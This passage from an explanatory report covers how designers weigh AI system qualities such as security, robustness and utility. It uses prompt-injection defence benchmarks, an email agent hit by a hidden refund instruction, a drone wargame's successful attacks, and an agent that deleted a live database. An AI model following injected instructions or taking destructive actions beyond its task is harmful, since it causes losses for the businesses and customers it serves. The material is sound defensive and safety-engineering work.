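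The price gap varies too. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran both models once on a podcast transcript, and Ergo was three to five times cheaper, not ten. Ergo also returned fewer verified links, 20 compared with 32 for Opus. If Ergo cost a quarter as much as Opus, trying Ergo first on Amazon's coding test and using Opus only when a perfect check found a failure would cost 60% as much as using Opus alone.

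Human checking can use up the rest of the savings. At Amazon's prices, trying Ergo first saves about $7.75 per task, which pays for less than eight minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. A company that already reviews every answer needs a second review only for the 35% of tasks that Ergo fails, so it still saves money as long as each review takes less than about 22 minutes.

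## How do designers set goals when these qualities conflict?

Designers cannot maximise every quality at once, so they have to decide what the system must do, under which conditions, and how much of its other qualities they will give up for it. A goal such as "the alert should be robust" specifies none of these. A hospital can agree to it and find out later that the nurses meant robust to new equipment, the security staff meant robust to attackers, and nobody had asked how many extra false alarms either kind of robustness was worth.

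### From a wish to a test

Developers can't build or test anything from a requirement as vague as "the system shall be secure", as Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues at the SEI point out in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024). They replace such requirements with quality attribute scenarios, a six-part format that software architects already use. The table fills in the six parts for a classifier (the sepsis alert) and for an agent that answers a shop's email, using illustrative numbers.

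| Part | Sepsis alert: robustness | Email agent: security |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Lactate readings are up to 10% too high or too low | An email hides an instruction to refund a stranger |
| Source | A new laboratory analyser | An attacker who knows the defence and can keep trying |
| Environment | Normal operation on the wards | Normal operation, with permission to pay refunds |
| Artifact (the part under test) | The model and its data-preparation code | The agent, its tools and its permissions |
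| Response | The alert still flags patients with sepsis | The agent ignores the instruction and answers the rest of the email |
| Response measure | Recall falls by at most 2 points, and with correct readings it is at least 80% at a precision of 20% | No stranger gets a refund in 3,000 attempts, and the agent completes at least 90% of ordinary requests |

Each measure ends with a condition that protects another quality. Without that condition, a team could make the alert robust to bad lactate readings by ignoring lactate, or make the agent secure by preventing it from ever paying refunds.

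A team can turn a scenario almost directly into a test. The stimulus and source determine what data the team needs, the environment determines the setting to reproduce, and the response measure determines what counts as a pass. For the sepsis alert, engineers could alter the lactate readings in copies of past patients' records, run the model on the originals and the copies, and compare the recall.

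Brower-Sinning and colleagues describe a hypothetical app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. It must be right at least 90% of the time in every section of the garden. It must also run on cheap loaned devices, where it has 512 MB of memory and can use at most 30% of the processor. These goals can conflict, because a model that works on every kind of photograph may be too large for the devices. Writing down both goals lets the garden's staff decide early which matters more.

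A precise measure can still be a poor one. The app passes its blur test if a statistical test finds no significant difference in accuracy between sharp and blurred photographs. With 100 of each, a fall from 90% to 82% would not be significant, so testing fewer photographs makes the goal easier to meet. A better goal would state the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and require enough photographs to rule out a bigger one. The app meets its interpretability goal if it returns a heat map with every answer, even if the map doesn't help anyone understand the answer.

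Several teams at one organisation have adopted a testing tool built on these scenarios. They report that it makes developers think beyond accuracy and catches failures before release. The tool's own developers collected this feedback without a comparison group, so it shows that teams can use the method but not how many failures it prevents.

### Which qualities come first

In *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, Pons and Ozkaya choose five qualities for the public sector: security, privacy, data centricity, sustainability and explainability. Data centricity means designing the software around how its data behave and change. Sustainability here means keeping a system sound while its data, model and software change at different speeds, and does not refer to energy.

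Medical devices that use AI show how these qualities can conflict. A device that keeps learning from patients could improve, but any change could also make it worse, so someone would have to test each new version before clinics used it. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by 2019 were therefore "locked", meaning that they always gave the same result for the same input. Locking made the devices predictable but gave up possible improvements. Since December 2024, FDA guidance has offered a compromise in which manufacturers can get planned changes approved in advance.

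*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 qualities that a team can test on a model and its data pipeline before adding them to a larger system. In a follow-up survey of 22 practitioners, reliability, testability, ease of deployment, correctness and robustness came out as the most important, while explainability was among the bottom five. When asked what people test or should test, respondents mentioned accuracy and similar measures far more often than anything else. They rated resistance to malicious use as the hardest quality to test.

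Developers also care a lot about speed. *Architecture Decisions in AI-based Systems Development* (2022) found that speed and the use of computing resources made up more than 35% of the qualities developers considered in design decisions, though its survey of 22 people is too small for the exact ranking of these qualities to mean much. A team that sets goals only for qualities it finds easy to test will have measurable targets for accuracy and speed but not for security.

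Some design decisions help several qualities at once. The slides for *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* recommend separating changes to the model from changes to the rest of the system for security, explainability and sustainability. *Overcoming Software Architecture Challenges for ML-Enabled Systems* (Ozkaya, 2021) adds monitorability to the list of qualities, since engineers can observe only what they have designed the model to expose. Both sets of slides offer advice from experienced architects but don't measure how much it helps.

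### Working back from the harm

A scenario tests only dangers that somebody has thought of. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for dangers before they cause an accident. It is routine in aviation and other safety-critical industries, but according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), people who build machine-learning systems seldom do it.

The SEI has worked with one method in particular, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its designers had in mind losses that happen even though every component works properly, as Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, explains. The PocketOS deletion comes close to this, since the access token was valid and Railway's API did what the request asked. Applied to that case, the analysis would run as follows:

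1. *Losses.* The team names what it must prevent, such as customers losing their bookings.
2. *Hazards.* It names the states that could lead to a loss. Here, the live database is gone and nobody can restore it quickly.
3. *Control structure.* It draws who can command what, and what information comes back. The developer instructs the agent, the agent sends requests to Railway, and Railway changes the database.
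4. *Unsafe control actions.* It takes each command and asks when that command would create a hazard.
5. *Scenarios and constraints.* It works out how each unsafe command could come about, and adds a rule that prevents it.

For the fourth step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four possibilities to check. The examples apply them to the command "delete this storage volume".

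| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | An old copy of customer data stays online after the firm should have removed it |
| Someone gives it and it causes harm | The agent deletes the live volume |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a volume before the backup has finished |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The deletion stops halfway and leaves a damaged database |

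The analysis leads to constraints a team can check. For instance, a token for test work must not be able to delete a live volume, and every deletion must wait 48 hours.

Schulker applied the method to a question-answering system for military planners, whose orders can run to more than 100 pages. The analysis identified 17 unsafe actions, including late answers, irrelevant documents and a person's failure to check the output. Schulker then compared these actions with existing measures of language models. Some kinds of measure were unrelated to the losses the planners had to prevent, and Schulker found no way in the research literature to measure the cyber and information security risks. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo have since filled part of that gap.

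*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and a generative model, and found that its main steps needed only a few adaptations. It is less clear whether STPA finds most of the dangers. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham ran an exercise in which defenders used the method to protect a swarm of surveillance drones around a military base, while attackers used a version of it to plan their attacks. The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 would have succeeded at least partly.

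In one successful attack, the attackers created ambiguous signals on one side of the base. The drone automatically flew off to investigate, leaving the real threat unwatched. No component had failed and nobody had tampered with the model. In another attack, soldiers disguised themselves as friendly troops, but this failed because the defenders had given their own side machine-readable tags. The exercise could not settle whether printed patterns would hide people from the drone's cameras, so Walsh and colleagues conclude that this needs a practical test. One exercise cannot establish how many attacks the method usually misses, but it shows that a completed hazard analysis can still miss half of the attacks a determined opponent will try.

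### Three ways to decide

Once a team has goals and measurements, it still has to choose a design. The table uses figures from Xu and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models against a fixed prompt-injection attack under six designs.

| Design | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Best choice when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 16.7% | Below 1.3 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 1.3 to 2.1 |
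| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.1% | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.5% | 2.8 to 4.9 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | Above 4.9 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | Never |

**A weighted sum** turns everything into one score, such as

$$\text{score} = \text{benign utility} - w \times \text{attack success rate}$$

The last column shows which design scores highest for each weight $w$. As $w$ rises from 1 to 5, every design except CaMeL scores highest at some point, so whoever sets $w$ largely makes the decision, and the score looks objective only because it doesn't show that judgement.

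A weighted sum also lets a gain in one quality make up for any loss in another. At a weight of 1, an undefended agent that attackers hijack one time in six scores best. A weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose design A has 90% utility and a 10% attack success rate, design B has 60% and 0%, and design C has 70% and 4%. C doesn't score best at any weight, although it is the best single design for a company that can accept a 5% attack success rate but not 10%.

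**Hard limits** avoid this problem. The team sets a limit on every quality except one, and maximises that one. If the team allowed at most 5% of attacks to succeed, it would choose Progent.

The method misleads designers when the limit is arbitrary or the measurement is close to the limit. Progent would have exceeded 5% with 21 more successful attacks out of 13,935, which is well within the margin of error of about 50 attacks. A team that wants to be confident of meeting the limit should choose IPIGuard. It should also check how much utility it would lose under a stricter limit. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% means switching from Progent to CapLite, which gives up nearly 16 points of utility. A limit also doesn't cover qualities that nobody thought to include, such as the number of questions the agent asks its user.

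**A Pareto front** requires no weights or limits. Here it rules out only CaMeL, because CapLite has higher utility and let no attack through. But these results are averages. With Gemma-4-12B, CaMeL completed more attacked tasks than CapLite, so a team using that model should keep CaMeL on its list.

The front still leaves five designs to choose from, and it becomes less helpful with each quality a team adds. If ten designs had unrelated strengths and weaknesses, on average about three would be on the front for two qualities, five for three qualities and seven for four. With all eight qualities on Gaston's list, the front would rule out almost none of them.

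The methods work better together. A team can first set hard limits on the harms it would not accept whatever the benefit, then drop the designs that others beat, and compare what it would gain and lose by choosing one remaining design over another. If it uses weights at this stage, it should try several values and see whether the choice changes.

### When robustness is worth its price

Sometimes a team can work out the weight from its own costs. Suppose an attacker alters a share $a$ of the inputs to an image classifier, and an error on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. The ordinary model gets $e$ per cent of unattacked inputs wrong and fails on every attacked one. The robust model gets $c$ points more of the unattacked inputs wrong, but gets $r$ per cent of the attacked ones right. The average costs per 100 inputs are

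$$\text{ordinary} = (1-a)\,e + 100\,a k \qquad \text{robust} = (1-a)(e + c) + a k\,(100 - r)$$

The robust model is cheaper when $akr$, the saving under attack, exceeds $(1-a)c$, the extra cost the rest of the time. This happens when

$$a > \frac{c}{c + kr}$$

Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on unaltered inputs and has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice when attackers alter more than $5.9/(5.9 + 75.28) \approx 7.3\%$ of the inputs. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.8%. The table repeats the calculation for the most robust model on two harder tests.

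| Test | Clean accuracy lost ($c$) | Robust accuracy ($r$) | Break-even, $k=1$ | Break-even, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 points | 75.3% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | 12.2 points | 62.1% | 16.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.0 points | 44.8% | 31.9% | 4.5% |

A website that filters banned pictures might find that 1% of uploads are disguised. Going by the CIFAR-10 figures, a robust filter would be worth having if letting a disguised picture through does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, but not if they do equal harm.

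The answer also depends on which ordinary model the team would otherwise use. The most robust CIFAR-10 model loses only about 2 points compared with networks of a similar design, which lowers the break-even from 7.3% to 2.6%. Bunzel describes a 2-point loss as a possible insurance premium and a 10-point loss as possibly unusable, but keeps clean and robust accuracy separate. Combining them requires a value for $k$, which cannot be obtained from a benchmark.

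One of the formula's assumptions is that the ordinary model fails on every attacked input. This is nearly true for the strong attacks in these tests, but real attackers may be less skilled. If the ordinary model got 20% of attacked inputs right, the robust model's advantage on those inputs would shrink from about 75 points to 55, and the break-even on CIFAR-10 would rise to 9.6%.

The formula also holds only if attackers behave the same way whichever model the team chooses. They may give up when a system is hard to fool, which makes the defence more valuable than the formula suggests. Or they may test their images in advance and send only those that get through. The robust model fails on about a quarter of attacked images, so attackers who can identify these will succeed nearly every time, and the defence will do little more than add to their work. A low share of attacks can also rise quickly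 once somebody discovers that the ordinary model is easy to fool.

The same reasoning applies to agents if $c$ is the loss of benign utility and $r$ is the fall in the attack success rate. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the PIGuard detector reduced utility by 22.8 points and the success rate of adaptive attacks by one point. Even if a hijacked task does 1,000 times as much harm as an unfinished one, PIGuard is worth using only when attackers target more than 2.2% of tasks. This calculation also shows how to set the weight $w$ in the weighted sum, which should be $ka/(1-a)$. If attackers target 1% of tasks and a hijack does 100 times as much harm as an unfinished task, $w$ is about 1 and the best design in the table is the one with no defence. If a hijack does 1,000 times as much harm, $w$ is about 10 and the best design is CapLite.

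### What a clean test record can establish

A goal such as "at most one harmful action in 1,000" needs a test large enough to support it. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

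To support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, a team therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Completing all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a failure would only show that the failure rate is probably below about 3%.

A team needs more trials if its plan allows for failures, about 4,700 for one failure and about 6,300 for two. It has to choose how many failures to allow before testing begins, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually pass a system that is too dangerous. If the team repairs a fault, it has a new system and must start the trials again.

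The test can also reject systems that meet the limit. An agent that does harm once in 2,000 tasks is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent would need a true rate of 1 in 10,000 to pass about three times in four.

The rule also requires independent trials that resemble real use. If 3,000 test emails are rewordings of 30 attacks, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 trials and shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

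Some limits are too strict to confirm by testing. Showing that a system meets the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Safety engineers therefore also rely on how the system is built. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis, redundancy, rigorous verification and real-time monitoring among the engineers' basic tools. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million, and 3,000 failure-free trials of each could support the one-in-1,000 figure. But those trials would not show that the safeguards are independent, and different AI models often make the same mistakes.

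Such calculations don't cover an adaptive attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. Suppose one input in a million makes an agent pay a stranger. A team running 3,000 random trials has only a 0.3% chance of finding it, but an attacker can search for it. The 3,000 attempts in the email agent's scenario therefore support a limit of 1 in 1,000 only for attacks like the ones tested. For other attacks, the shop has to rely on rules in ordinary code, such as one that allows refunds only to the original buyer.

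### Designs that ease the conflict

A trade-off between two qualities of a model need not become a trade-off for the whole system. Designers can reduce the harm from the model's mistakes in several ways without making the model more accurate or robust.

**Sending uncertain cases to people.** Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and the 20 cases it is least sure about contain 6 of those errors. If staff decide these 20 and get 2 wrong, the total falls from 10 errors to 6. When reviewers are reliable, a team should send a case to them if

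$$\text{chance of an error} \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of a review}$$

With a $3 review and a $60 error, that means any case with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

This works only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and if the reviewers have time to look. Staff who see too many warnings stop reading them, as they did with Epic's sepsis alerts. An attacker can exploit this, and one of the 21 attacks in Walsh and colleagues' exercise was to overwhelm the drones' operator with alerts from many drones at once.

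**Limiting permissions.** Suppose 95 of every 100 refunds at a shop are for $50 or less. The agent could pay those by itself, up to $1,000 a day, and pass the rest to staff. Whatever an attacker writes, the shop cannot lose more than $1,000 a day, as long as the code that enforces the limits works. The agent loses little usefulness because the limits affect few customers. It loses more when ordinary tasks need the same permissions as an attack, as in the Slack tasks where CaMeL lost most of its utility.

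**Making actions reversible.** If a company notices nine in ten wrongful deletions within 48 hours, delaying permanent erasure by 48 hours prevents 90% of the losses, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. However, the company pays for two more days of storage, and customers who want their data gone have to wait. Some actions can't be undone, but an agent can often prepare them and leave the final step to a person. It can save an email as a draft, for example, or propose a database change for someone to approve.

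**Setting stricter limits as autonomy grows.** The less people check, the fewer mistakes an agent can be allowed to make. Suppose a company accepts one harmful action a month from an agent that takes 10,000 actions, and people catch a share $d$ of the harmful ones in time. The agent's own rate of harmful actions must then stay below

$$p = \frac{1}{10{,}000\,(1-d)}$$

The table combines this limit with the $3/n$ rule. The shares caught are assumptions.

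| How the agent works | Harmful actions caught | Limit for the agent | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The agent acts, and people can undo it for 48 hours | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| The agent acts alone and nobody can undo it | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A company can start by having a person approve every action, then use the records to decide whether to give the agent more freedom. It should measure the share of mistakes that people catch, for instance by inserting a few known ones, because someone who has approved 1,000 correct actions in a row may no longer read the next one. If the share caught falls from 90% to 50%, five times as many mistakes get through, so the agent must make one-fifth as many to keep the company within its limit.

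### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy, interpretability and fairness. It warns that improving them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy. For example, it notes that interpretability can conflict with both privacy and accuracy, and that methods that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce.

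NIST's framework leaves organisations to settle these conflicts and to decide how much risk they will tolerate. Measurements can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake in each setting, and organisations should make it openly and be able to justify it. The framework comes closest to a hard limit when severe harm is happening or catastrophic risks are present. It says organisations should then safely stop developing and using the system until they can manage the risk.

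The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lives. Providers have several more specific duties:

- They must state the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in its instructions.
- They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups or fail-safe plans.
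- If the system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.
- Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned data or models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not set numerical levels or rank the three. If adversarial training lowers accuracy by six points, the provider has to argue that the system's accuracy and robustness are both appropriate for its purpose.

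These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

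Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

The missing standards would define "appropriate" more precisely. The law presumes that a system that follows the official European standards meets the requirements they cover. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality in their organisations. The others were still in development, so for now providers have to choose their own thresholds for accuracy, robustness and security, and be ready to defend them.
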